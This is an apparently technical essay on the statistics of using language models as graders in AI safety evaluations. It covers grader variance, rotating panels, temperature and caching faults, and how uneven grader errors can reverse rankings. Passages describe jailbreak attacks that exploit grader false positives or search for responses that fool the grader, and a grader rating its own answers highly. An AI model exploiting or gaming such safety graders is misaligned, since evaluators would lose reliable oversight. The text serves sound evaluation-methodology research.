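Adding detail to a grading prompt may change the standard that graders apply. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a University of Stuttgart study, ten models judged whether answers to questions were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the graders' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the grader model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. A brief prompt and a detailed one are therefore best treated as different rubrics, even if they are meant to set the same standard.

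Some gradings also need repeating with nothing changed, because otherwise chance variation can look like an effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much less often a grader agrees with itself after a rewording than after an unchanged repeat. Across 25 graders and 880 items, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered scores and by no more than 0.057 on the others.

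Having the same grader score responses again is more useful for diagnosing error than for making scores more precise. Huang and colleagues found that their graders were far more consistent with themselves than with one another, and conclude that using different graders reduces error where additional repeats would not. Regrading a random subset, perhaps a tenth of the responses, should normally be enough to measure chance variation.

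### A fixed panel or a sample of graders

Suppose three language models grade two systems, and all three favor system A. If the evaluator claims only that A is safer according to these three graders, graders are a *fixed* facet, and a replication would use the same three. If the evaluator claims that A would also be safer according to other graders of the same kind, graders are a *random* facet, and a replication could use different ones.

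Treating a facet as fixed, rather than as a sample from a larger set, can raise a reliability coefficient without changing any data. Huebner and colleagues analyzed 419 pupils' texts, which two raters had scored on eight scales such as vocabulary and spelling. If the eight scales are a sample of the many ways to judge writing, the dependability coefficient is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.07) = 0.89. If they are the only scales of interest, it is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.03) = 0.95. The coefficients differ because some pupils are relatively better at spelling than at vocabulary, and this unevenness is error in the first calculation but part of the pupil's true score in the second. The researchers warn against treating a facet as fixed just to get a higher coefficient.

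By the same arithmetic, if the panel is fixed, a grader's favoritism toward one system becomes part of that system's true score, because the claim is only about what this panel would conclude. That may be acceptable if a contract or company policy names the grader. Messing also treats graders as fixed, because evaluators choose them deliberately, and treats prompts and requests as random. But someone who wants to know which system is safer usually isn't interested in a particular grader and needs a claim that extends beyond the panel. The evaluator still has to say which graders that claim covers, since nobody draws graders at random from a complete list.

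### Why more items can't replace a second grader

The two-way table in the previous section averaged over requests. With separate terms for items and repeats, each score is a sum of effects for the system $s$, the item $i$, the grader $g$ and all their combinations, plus chance. When two systems share the same items and graders, every term that doesn't involve the system cancels in the difference between them. The error variance for relative comparisons is therefore

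$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sg}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sig}}{n_i n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_g n_r}$$

for $n_i$ items, $n_g$ graders and $n_r$ repeats. The first term comes from systems that do unusually well or badly on particular items, and the second from graders that favor particular systems. The third comes from graders' reactions to particular responses, and the last from chance variation between repeats.

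The generalizability coefficient is $\sigma^2_s / (\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\delta)$. With one grader and more and more items, every term of $\sigma^2_\delta$ shrinks to zero except $\sigma^2_{sg}$, which is not divided by the number of items. So

$$\lim_{n_i \to \infty} E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sg}}$$

With a single grader, adding items raises reliability only up to a limit, called the single-grader ceiling, because a grader that is too lenient with one system will be just as lenient on that system's next thousand responses. For the same reason, the smallest detectable difference, $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$, can't fall below $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_{sg}}$ with one grader. The ceiling applies to claims about graders in general; if the claim is about one named grader, enough items will bring reliability arbitrarily close to 1.

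The formula is standard, and *Ask Which, Not How Good*, by Atul Anand, provides values for it. On MT-Bench, the system variance was 0.044, the system-by-item variance 0.286 and the three-way variance 0.267. Anand's other results imply about 0.029 for the system-by-grader variance and 0.12 for chance. The table shows the resulting generalizability coefficients with a single repeat.

| Items | 1 grader | 2 graders | 5 graders | 25 graders |
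|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Adding a second grader at 30 items helps about as much as raising the number of items to 1,000. But with only 30 items, even an unlimited number of graders would leave the coefficient at 0.82. Anand reports that MT-Bench needs 25 graders to reach 0.8, but that figure is for 30 items. With the benchmark's full 80 questions, five graders are enough, which takes 400 verdicts per system instead of 750.

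As the number of verdicts per system grows, it is best to add both items and graders. For MT-Bench, Anand calculates that 120 verdicts per system are best split across 30 items and 4 graders, and 1,080 verdicts across 108 items and 10 graders. At every budget, it was best to have each grader judge each item only once.

Ignoring the grader term also makes confidence intervals too narrow, and collecting more data makes the problem worse. Messing used comparisons from Chatbot Arena to simulate evaluations with one grader and one prompt. The nominal 95% intervals covered the average over all graders and prompts reasonably well with 100 comparisons per model, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the additional comparisons narrowed the interval around that one grader's average.

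### Ceilings on general-quality benchmarks

Anand measured the ceiling on four sets of general questions, using a total of 350,000 judgments. Each grader scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The nine graders included a model chosen because it was weak, an outdated model, and a second copy of another grader, accessed through a different provider. The other six were current models from two companies.

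| Item set | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Smallest detectable difference (30 items, one of the nine graders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 points |
| Items screened to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.24 points |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.71 points |

Including poor graders lowers every ceiling, so a reliability figure means little without a list of the graders it covers. The intervals are also wide. For MT-Bench with the six current graders, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

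Better instructions can help as much as better graders. MT-Bench comes with its own grading prompt, a ten-point scale, and reference answers for some categories. Switching from the generic prompt to these raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same systems, items and graders. The number of graders needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

Anand collected 60 improvements that papers had reported on similar scales. After conversion to a five-point scale, the median improvement was 0.28 points, smaller than any of the detectable differences in the table. Most of these papers used other benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. But 17 of the improvements were on MT-Bench, and all 17 were smaller than the 0.54 points that one grader can detect with all 80 of the benchmark's questions. A different grader could easily have reversed the improvements, though they may still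 be real.

### Pairwise grading

A grader can choose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one separately. Anand had four graders compare each of twelve systems with the same baseline model on 24 items. In the final analysis of 11 systems, the single-grader ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1), and it was still at least 0.95 without the oldest models. Graders apparently agree much more easily on which of two responses is better than on what score each deserves.

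One grader can still miss small differences when the ceiling is this high. The system-by-grader variance was only 0.0011, but by the formula above, this alone puts the smallest detectable difference in win rate at 9.2 percentage points. The ceiling is high because the systems were very different, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Across 53 published comparisons of win rates, the median improvement was 7.0 points, and 70% of the improvements were too small to detect with one grader. The number of items, which Anand gives as the reason, matters less than the number of graders. Going from 500 items to 805 lowers the detectable difference only from 10.1 points to 9.8, while adding a second grader lowers it to between 7 and 8.

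Pairwise grading also favors the response that comes first. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often in that position. If every system took the first position against the baseline, a constant bonus would cancel in comparisons between the systems. But the bonus varied, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and a maximum of 25. Some of this variation may be chance, since each system's figure comes from about 20 items. Grading every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the bias but doubles the number of comparisons to grade.

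A pairwise grader could judge which of two responses gives more harmful help. This would suit an ordinal claim, but it would not give a harmful-response rate, since the worse of two responses may still be harmless. The grader also needs an option to declare a tie when both systems refuse, which is common with well-defended models. Otherwise it will have to choose on irrelevant grounds such as tone or position.

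### Applying these results to harmful-or-harmless verdicts

The ceiling formula follows from the design, so it holds for any kind of score, including yes-or-no verdicts. The measured values may not hold for safety scores, because they come from graders who judged general quality. The closest safety figure so far is the coefficient of 0.85 from Zhang's data, which covers changes of prompt but not of grader model.

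Harmful-or-harmless verdicts shouldn't be expected to have the high ceiling of pairwise grading. Both have only two possible outcomes, but for a verdict the grader judges each response alone against a fixed standard, as when giving a score, so graders can still differ about where harm begins. Position bias can't arise, because the grader sees only one response. A low ceiling may also exaggerate the danger to a ranking, because the system-by-grader variance includes cases where some graders put wider gaps between systems without changing their order.

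The chance error in yes-or-no verdicts also varies with the rate of unsafe responses. With 400 responses, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points at a rate of 30% and 0.7 at a rate of 2%. A single minimum detectable difference for all systems will be too large for comparing two very safe models and too small for comparing two dangerous ones.

Many safety requests contribute little to the comparison between systems. On AILuminate, graders judged 94% of responses safe, and Messing found that their disagreements were concentrated in the remaining 6%. One option is to choose items that separate systems, as Anand did for the screened set. A model that was not on the grading panel scored five systems' answers to 71 candidate questions, and the 38 questions with the most variation between systems qualified. The screened set had ten times the system variance of MT-Bench. But its system-by-item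 variance was also higher, at 0.474 compared with 0.286, because the order of the systems differed between questions.

A safety evaluator who screens requests this way should use separate responses for the screening. Otherwise, the screening may select requests because one system happened to answer them unusually badly, and those same answers would then count against it. Requests that every model refuses don't help rank the models, but removing them raises every harmful-response rate, and the resulting order applies only to the kind of request that remains.

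### Rotating graders across requests

Full crossing multiplies the cost of grading by the number of graders. *CyclicJudge* proposes a rotation that costs no more than using a single grader. The evaluator shuffles the requests and assigns graders in turn, so with five graders, the first scores requests 1, 6, 11 and so on. Shuffling is essential because one grader could otherwise get most of the requests on a single subject in a benchmark sorted by topic.

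For any one system, let $\gamma_g$ be the difference between grader $g$'s average score and the whole panel's average. These offsets add up to zero over the panel by definition, so rotating the graders so that each scores the same number of responses cancels the offsets in the system's final score. If the evaluator picks a grader at random for each response, some graders will score more responses than others, and part of their offsets will remain. Having the whole panel score every response also removes the offsets, but it uses a full panel of verdicts on one response when they could have covered several.

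The researchers tested this on MT-Bench with five models, which also served as the graders. They drew 5,000 samples of verdicts with a budget of five per question and compared the ranking from each sample with the ranking from the full data. In the table, $N$ is the total number of verdicts, $K$ the number of graders, $\sigma^2_\beta$ the variance between a system's responses to the same question, $\sigma^2_\gamma$ the variance of the offsets, and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ the residual variance. The error variance excludes variance from the choice of questions, which is the same in every row.

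| Assignment | Error variance | Mean tau with the full panel | Different system ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader for everything | $\sigma^2_\gamma + (\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon)/N$ | 0.66 | 51% |
| Random grader for each response | $(\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon)/N$ | 0.92 | 33% |
| All graders for each response | $(K\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon)/N$ | 0.94 | 27% |
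| Rotation | $(\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon)/N$ | 0.96 | 20% |

The biggest improvement comes from using more than one grader. On MindEval, the mental-health benchmark, a single grader put a different system first 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did. Rotating graders reproduces the full panel's results with less grading, but it can't correct errors that all the graders share.

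Each grader's offset is specific to a system, so it includes both the grader's severity and any favoritism toward that system. Rotating graders therefore gives each system the same score, on average, as the full panel would. When comparing systems, the evaluator should have the same grader score every system's response to a given request. This design is close to what Riley and colleagues recommend for human raters.

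Finding out which grader favors which system still requires full crossing. If five graders rotate through 400 requests, each sees only 80 responses from each system. At a harmful-response rate of 15%, the gap between two systems under one grader would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, and two graders' gaps would come from different requests. A grader could therefore be five points too lenient with one system without anyone noticing.

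Rotation is also risky when an attack gets many attempts per request and needs only one success. If the graders take turns on the attempts, the grader most likely to call a response harmful will decide many of the outcomes, because a single "harmful" verdict counts as a success. The graders' offsets cancel in averages, but not under this rule. One grader should therefore score all the attempts at a given request, with rotation only between requests.

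A sensible compromise is to cross all the graders and prompts on a small pilot sample, as Messing recommends, and use rotation for the rest. The pilot can also reveal graders not worth including. In the MT-Bench test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them between 5.99 and 8.68. Qwen also rated its own answers as tied for first, while the other four graders all put them last.

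### Faults that hide error

A grader can look more consistent than it is when an online service stores its replies and resends them for identical requests. Anand initially received identical stored replies for 99.8% of the repeated gradings, which made the chance variation appear to be zero. The fault was discovered only because the logs recorded an identifier for every reply. Evaluators should turn off this storage before repeating gradings and check the identifiers afterward.

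Graders may also return nothing. Some of Anand's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, used up their length limit and returned empty replies. With the longer MT-Bench prompt, this happened so often with one grader that Anand had to drop it from the panel, along with 12 of 50 items. In a safety evaluation, missing verdicts could easily be more common for harmful responses, because the grader may refuse to discuss them. Suppose 40 of a system's 400 responses are harmful, and the grader returns nothing for 20 of those 40. Ignoring the empty replies would lower the measured rate from 10% to 20 / 380, or 5.3%. If this happened with only one system, it could reverse a ranking. Evaluators should count missing verdicts separately for each system and check whether the ranking would stay the same if all of them were counted as "harmful".

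Setting a grader's temperature to zero doesn't make its verdicts reproducible, although many evaluators assume it does. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined a safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program never set the temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0, and verdicts on some borderline items differed in up to about half of 20 identical runs. Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under various settings. Even when the grader always had to choose its most probable next word, verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting.

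*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports similar results for two OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also finds flipped verdicts in graders that chose the safer of two responses, and suggests that some are harmless because a tiny computational difference can change the choice when a grader considers the two responses about equally safe.

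Flips of this kind matter a lot when one verdict decides whether a product passes, but much less for a ranking based on hundreds of responses. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses for flattery five times at each of three temperatures. As the temperature rose, the typical spread of its scores for one response grew from 0.07 to 1.01, but the rank correlation between its average scores and the correct order stayed near 0.88. This was an easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels. A low temperature can also mislead, because a grader that only slightly favors one verdict will give it nearly every time and appear certain.

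Finally, several graders from one model family are not as good as the same number of independent graders. If the graders' leniencies toward particular systems have a correlation of $r$, averaging over $n_g$ graders reduces the system-by-grader variance only to

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{sg}\,[1 + (n_g - 1)\,r]}{n_g}$$

Three graders with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and adding more graders can never raise that above two. In a test of five open-weight models, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them. If this is a ratio of variances, and different families are independent, the correlation within a family is about 0.54. Running one model through two providers adds even less information, since the two copies differed at most 5% as much as two distinct models did. *JudgeSense* deals with this problem by not counting closely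 related versions of a model as separate evidence.

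## How grader errors preserve or reverse an order

A panel of graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Whether wrong verdicts change the order of two systems depends on two error rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a system's true harmful-response rate is $a$, the grader will on average report

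$$\text{observed rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both use this formula for attack success rates, with $a$ as the true success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. This grader would turn a true rate of 10% into 36%, and 90% into 84%. The measured rate would match the true rate only at 75%, where false alarms and misses cancel. An evaluator with human labels can estimate the error rates and correct for them, but a claim about order may not need the correction.

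### Equal error rates

Suppose the grader has the same TPR and FPR for systems A and B. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,(a_A - a_B)$$

The difference TPR − FPR is called Youden's index, or $J$. If $J$ is positive, the system with the higher true rate also has the higher observed rate, and the observed gap is $J$ times the true gap. The grader in the example has a $J$ of 0.6, so a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 12. If $J$ is zero, the grader flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so every system has the same observed rate. If $J$ is negative, the system with the higher true rate has the lower observed rate.

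Equal error rates would also produce the stretched gaps in Zhang's HarmBench data. If each prompt has its own TPR and FPR, and both are the same for every model, the rates it reports are a straight-line function of the true rates, with slope $J$. Zhang's slopes would then mean that $J$ was about three times as large for the strictest prompt as for the most lenient. But the fit doesn't prove that the error rates were equal, because an error that every prompt makes about the same model would not change the pattern.

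### Unequal error rates

*Differential grader error* means that the TPR or the FPR differs between the systems. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s, and Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, applies their decomposition to language-model graders. One way to derive it is to imagine grading B's responses with A's error rates, which would give an observed rate of $\mathrm{FPR}_A + J_A a_B$. A's observed rate differs from this imaginary rate only because the true rates differ. The imaginary rate differs from B's actual observed rate only because the error rates differ. Adding the two differences gives

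$$\text{observed gap} = J_A\,(a_A - a_B) + \big[\,a_B\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR} + (1-a_B)\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR}\,\big]$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{TPR}$ and $\Delta\mathrm{FPR}$ are A's error rates minus B's. The bracket is a weighted average of the two differences, since the weights $a_B$ and $1-a_B$ add up to 1. So if neither error rate differs by more than $d$ between the systems, the bracket can't be larger than $d$ either.

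A leads B if its rate is higher, which makes A the more dangerous model or the stronger attack. If A's observed lead is larger than $d$, the bracket can't account for all of it, so $J_A(a_A - a_B)$ must be positive. A's true rate is then higher than B's, provided that the grader's TPR exceeds its FPR on A's responses. The true lead is also at least the observed lead minus $d$, because $J_A$ is never more than 1. To allow for sampling error in a finite sample, the lower confidence limit of the observed lead should exceed $d$, not just the lead itself.

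The share of responses that are harmful determines which error rate matters more. If B gives harmful help in 5% of its responses, a 20-point difference in TPR changes the observed gap by only 1 point, but a 20-point difference in FPR changes it by 19. False positives therefore matter most when comparing very safe models, and missed harmful responses matter more when comparing attacks that usually succeed.

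The rule is cautious, so an observed lead smaller than $d$ may still be correct. The bracket reverses an order only if it has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in magnitude than $J_A$ times that gap. A grader that is too harsh on the more dangerous system exaggerates the difference but keeps the order. A low $J$ makes reversals easier because it shrinks the true gap's effect on the observed rates. For example, the weak grader with a kappa of 0.20 shrank a 20-point gap to 4 points, and a 6-point difference in FPR was enough to cancel it.

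### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems, A and B, both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the grader is 80% accurate on each. But the expected observed success rates are 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B.

When half the responses are harmful, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6 for both systems. The observed rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. Solving the two equations for each system gives the TPR and FPR values in the table.

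| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa with the truth | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Both error rates are 0.14 higher for B, so $d$ is 0.14, and the observed gap is also 0.14. Two equally dangerous systems can therefore show a gap as large as $d$, so no threshold smaller than $d$ would be safe without more information about the errors.

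Two equally dangerous systems could appear 40 points apart if the grader mostly misses harmful outputs from one and mostly raises false alarms on the other. At 80% accuracy and a true rate of 50%, a grader that makes only misses reports 30%, and one that makes only false alarms reports 70%. Comparing accuracy, kappa or Youden's index would not reveal the problem, because all three are identical for the two systems.

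The same error rates can reverse an order. Suppose B's true rate is 40% instead of 50%. Its observed rate is then 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.54, while A's is still 0.46. A therefore looks 8 points safer than B, although its true rate is 10 points higher. B would look safer only if its true rate were more than about 23 points below A's, since 0.14 / 0.6 is about 0.23.

### Where unequal errors come from

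Chouldechova and colleagues cite the developers of one jailbreak, who found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely. A rule-based grader and a GPT-4-based grader both often misclassified these answers as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that graders' error rates vary with response length. HarmBench reports that measured attack success rates fall as models write longer responses, yet more text at the end of a harmful answer should not normally make it harmless. A model that writes long responses might therefore look safer than one that writes short responses.

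Attacks can have the same effect. Some add strings of nonsense characters to the request, which can cause a model to produce made-up content that graders count as a success. The grader used for Generation Exploitation flagged responses that contained only special control symbols, until the developers filtered them out.

Chouldechova and colleagues quote figures in which two graders ranked the same two models in opposite orders. A rule-based grader gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave the same jailbreak 64% and 36%. Sampling error aside, a grader with a positive $J$ and the same error rates on both models would rank them correctly. At least one of these graders must therefore have had different error rates on the two models or a $J$ that was not positive, whatever definition of success one adopts.

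On tau-bench, Li found a reversal whose cause was easier to trace. In this test, language-model agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a check of the final database shows whether they succeeded. By this measure, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With GPT-6 Sol as the grader, GPT-4o's rate appeared to be 17.8 points higher (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

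Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the database check doesn't test for. Nearly a third of Sol's rejections of Claude's successful conversations cited this rule, while none of its rejections of GPT-4o's did. Someone who cares about the policy might agree with some of those rejections, but if success means completing the customer's task, Sol's verdicts reversed the order. Sol's Youden's index on the retail tasks was 0.11, so if its error rates had been the same for both models, the 9-point gap would have appeared as about 1 point.

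A safety grader that reacts to disclaimers could reverse an order in the same way.

### Different requests can produce different error rates

Error rates can differ between systems even if the grader treats them identically on every request. Suppose a benchmark tests systems A and B on 100 requests. A gives harmful help with 20 cybercrime requests that B refuses, B gives harmful help with 15 copyright requests that A refuses, and both refuse the rest. The grader catches 40% of harmful responses about cybercrime and 90% of those about copyright, and it never flags a refusal.

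| | True rate | Harmful responses flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 40% of 20 | 8% |
| System B | 15% | 90% of 15 | 13.5% |

The order reverses because A's harmful responses are mostly the kind this grader misses. The grader is not biased against B, since it would have treated a harmful cybercrime answer from B just as leniently as one from A.

Li gives the general formula for a grader that treats both systems alike on each request. If $J_t$ is the grader's Youden's index on request $t$, and $D_t$ is 1 when only A's response is harmful, −1 when only B's is, and 0 otherwise, the expected observed gap over $N$ requests is

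$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} J_t D_t$$

Requests on which both systems are harmful or both are harmless drop out of the comparison, so the order depends on the grader's accuracy on requests where the systems differ, which may be worse than its overall accuracy. In Li's analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels, the average index was 0.67 on tasks where two agents had the same outcome but 0.55 where one succeeded and the other failed. This evidence is only suggestive, because choosing tasks by their outcomes also selects tasks with more labeling mistakes.

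The remedy for this problem depends on its cause. If A's harmful responses come mostly from one category, an evaluator can compare the systems within each category, or use a grader that judges that category more accurately. Neither step would help if the grader reacted to A's style in every category.

### Repeated attempts multiply false positives

False positives accumulate when one success in $K$ attempts is enough. If a grader falsely flags a harmless response with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, Nguyen and colleagues give the probability of at least one false success on a request as

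$$1-(1-f)^K$$

This is the FPR for the request as a whole, and it is the value that belongs in the formula for the observed rate.

An attack with more attempts therefore gains more from the same grader's false positives. Suppose attack C makes one attempt per request and truly succeeds on 30% of requests. Attack D makes 50 attempts per request and truly succeeds on 10%, with one harmful response each time. The grader catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones, whichever attack produced them. C's observed rate is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70, or about 28%. When all 50 of D's attempts fail, the grader still flags at least one response 39.5% of the time. D's observed rate is therefore about 45%, including 36 points from requests on which every attempt failed. Even a 1% false positive rate per response puts the weaker attack 17 points ahead in this example.

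Matching the number of attempts removes this advantage, but it can magnify the advantage of an attack whose harmless responses the grader wrongly flags more often. The table shows how often two attacks would get false successes if the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of one attack's harmless responses and 1% of the other's.

| Attempts per request | $f$ = 0.5% | $f$ = 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
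| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 22.2% | 39.5% | 17.3 points |
| 100 | 39.4% | 63.4% | 24.0 points |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 points |

A half-point difference would be hard to detect by checking single responses, but it grows to 24 points after 100 attempts. By 1,000 attempts it has almost disappeared, but only because the grader now reports success on nearly every request for both attacks.

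Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the grader wrongly flagged every harmless response to 1% of the requests and none of the harmless responses to the rest, the FPR would stay at 1% however many attempts the attacker made. Real errors probably fall between full independence and this case, so the formula is best read as an estimate of how bad the problem could get.

An attack's search can also favor responses that the grader misjudges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes attacks that find false positives by chance over many attempts from attacks that use a grader's scores to guide their search. The second kind may find responses that fool the grader instead of responses that help an attacker. The grader's error rate on randomly chosen responses is then a poor guide to its error rate on the ones the attack selects. This risk is greatest when the same model guides the attack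 and gives the final verdict. Qwen3-30B did both for PAIR in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, who recommend using an independent final grader where possible.

In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, correcting for false positives moved the Best-of-N attack, which samples many altered versions of each request, from first place to last. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If the grader's errors are independent across attempts, requiring at least two flags out of 50 attempts would lower the false success rate from 39.5% to about 9%. The stricter rule would also miss some requests on which the attack obtained exactly one harmful answer, so requests with a single flag are best checked by hand.

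### Errors that all graders share

Generalizability theory, like kappa, compares graders with one another and not with the truth. This matters most when the graders make the same differential error. If three graders all made the error behind the earlier reversal, they could agree with one another and still rank the systems in the wrong order.

| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 40% | A higher by 10 |
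| Grader 1 | 46% | 54% | B higher by 8 |
| Grader 2 | 41% | 49% | B higher by 8 |
| Grader 3 | 56% | 64% | B higher by 8 |

The graders differ in severity but agree exactly on the gap between the systems' scores, so there is no system-by-grader interaction. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 1, even though every grader ranks the systems in the wrong order.

To see why the analysis misses the error, split each observed rate as follows:

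$$X_{sg} = a_s + \beta_s + \nu_g + \nu_{sg}$$

Here $a_s$ is the system's true rate and $\beta_s$ is the error that all the graders share on that system. The severity and the remainder are as before. Because $a_s$ and $\beta_s$ are the same for every grader, comparing graders cannot separate them. The estimated variance between systems is therefore the variance of $a_s + \beta_s$. A shared error can raise the generalizability coefficient, and could produce a high coefficient for systems that are all equally safe. Adding graders with the same error only makes the estimate of $a_s + \beta_s$ more precise.

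Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of a reversed order, although the graders were judging correctness, not harm. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals were well clear of zero. Mistral Large's Youden's index was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4's was 0.18 and 0.53.

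These observed rates have a generalizability coefficient above 0.99 under the formulas from the variance analysis. Two systems and two graders are far too few for a serious estimate, but an evaluator without the answer key would have seen nothing wrong. The graders came from different developers, so choosing graders from different model families would not have prevented the mistake.

Two papers give reason to expect such errors elsewhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models' own answers to grade other models. Each grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, and to underrate more accurate ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, safety graders were nearly unanimous about the responses to several requests but disagreed with the human labels. When all the other graders got a response wrong, the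 remaining grader was also much less accurate than usual, with an accuracy of 17% in one case. Shared mistakes distort a ranking only if they affect some systems more than others, and neither result shows that this happens with safety graders.

In a study of 35 coding agents, Li did find shared errors that varied between systems. The agents wrote patches for software problems, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol all accepted failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents. Among failed patches for the same problems, the graders' false positive rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Some of the failed patches may have been correct, since another model disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample that most graders had accepted. But it didn't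 disagree more often when the patches came from stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

Each grader's overall ranking of the agents matched the tests' ranking fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79. The error mostly favored agents that were better, which offset some of the shrinkage from the graders' other mistakes. It did more harm in close comparisons. For one upgrade of a Claude-based agent, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while grading by GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol showed significant improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. But none of the 20 upgrades in the study produced a statistically significant reversal.

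Majority voting did not help with the coding agents. The average error in the comparisons was 4.3 points with the vote and 3.8 with a single grader. Combining verdicts worked much better on tau-bench, where Sol leaned toward GPT-4o and the other three graders leaned toward Claude. Requiring at least three of the four votes for a success reduced the error in the retail comparison to 0.5 points, but requiring only two exaggerated the gap by 8.3 points.

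## Testing whether graders treat the compared systems alike

A vote among graders can reduce uneven errors or leave them in place, and the verdicts alone don't show which happened. In Li's experiments, software tests and database records revealed the errors. Safety evaluators seldom have such records, so they need other ways to check whether a grader is equally strict with every system. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare groups of people, because a difference in average scores means little if the test works differently in each group. A test that works the same way in every group has *measurement invariance*.

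### Levels of invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. Let $X$ be the score, $\xi$ the quality that the test is supposed to measure, and $g$ the group. The test is invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$ and every group, where $F$ is the distribution of the scores. Two people with the same amount of the quality then have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues mainly argue that personality and intelligence tests made for people fail this condition when language models take them, but the definition also covers comparisons between models. In a safety evaluation, the systems are the groups, $\xi$ is the harmfulness of a response, and the grader takes the place of the test. A grader is invariant if equally harmful responses have the same chance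 of being flagged, whichever system wrote them.

Researchers usually test invariance in stages. They assume that the score for a response from system $s$ is

$$X = c_s + b_s\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

with an intercept $c_s$, a slope $b_s$ and random error $\varepsilon$, and then ask how much of this equation is the same for every system.

| Level | Same for every system | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
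| Configural | The quality that the scores reflect | Ordering one system's responses by harmfulness |
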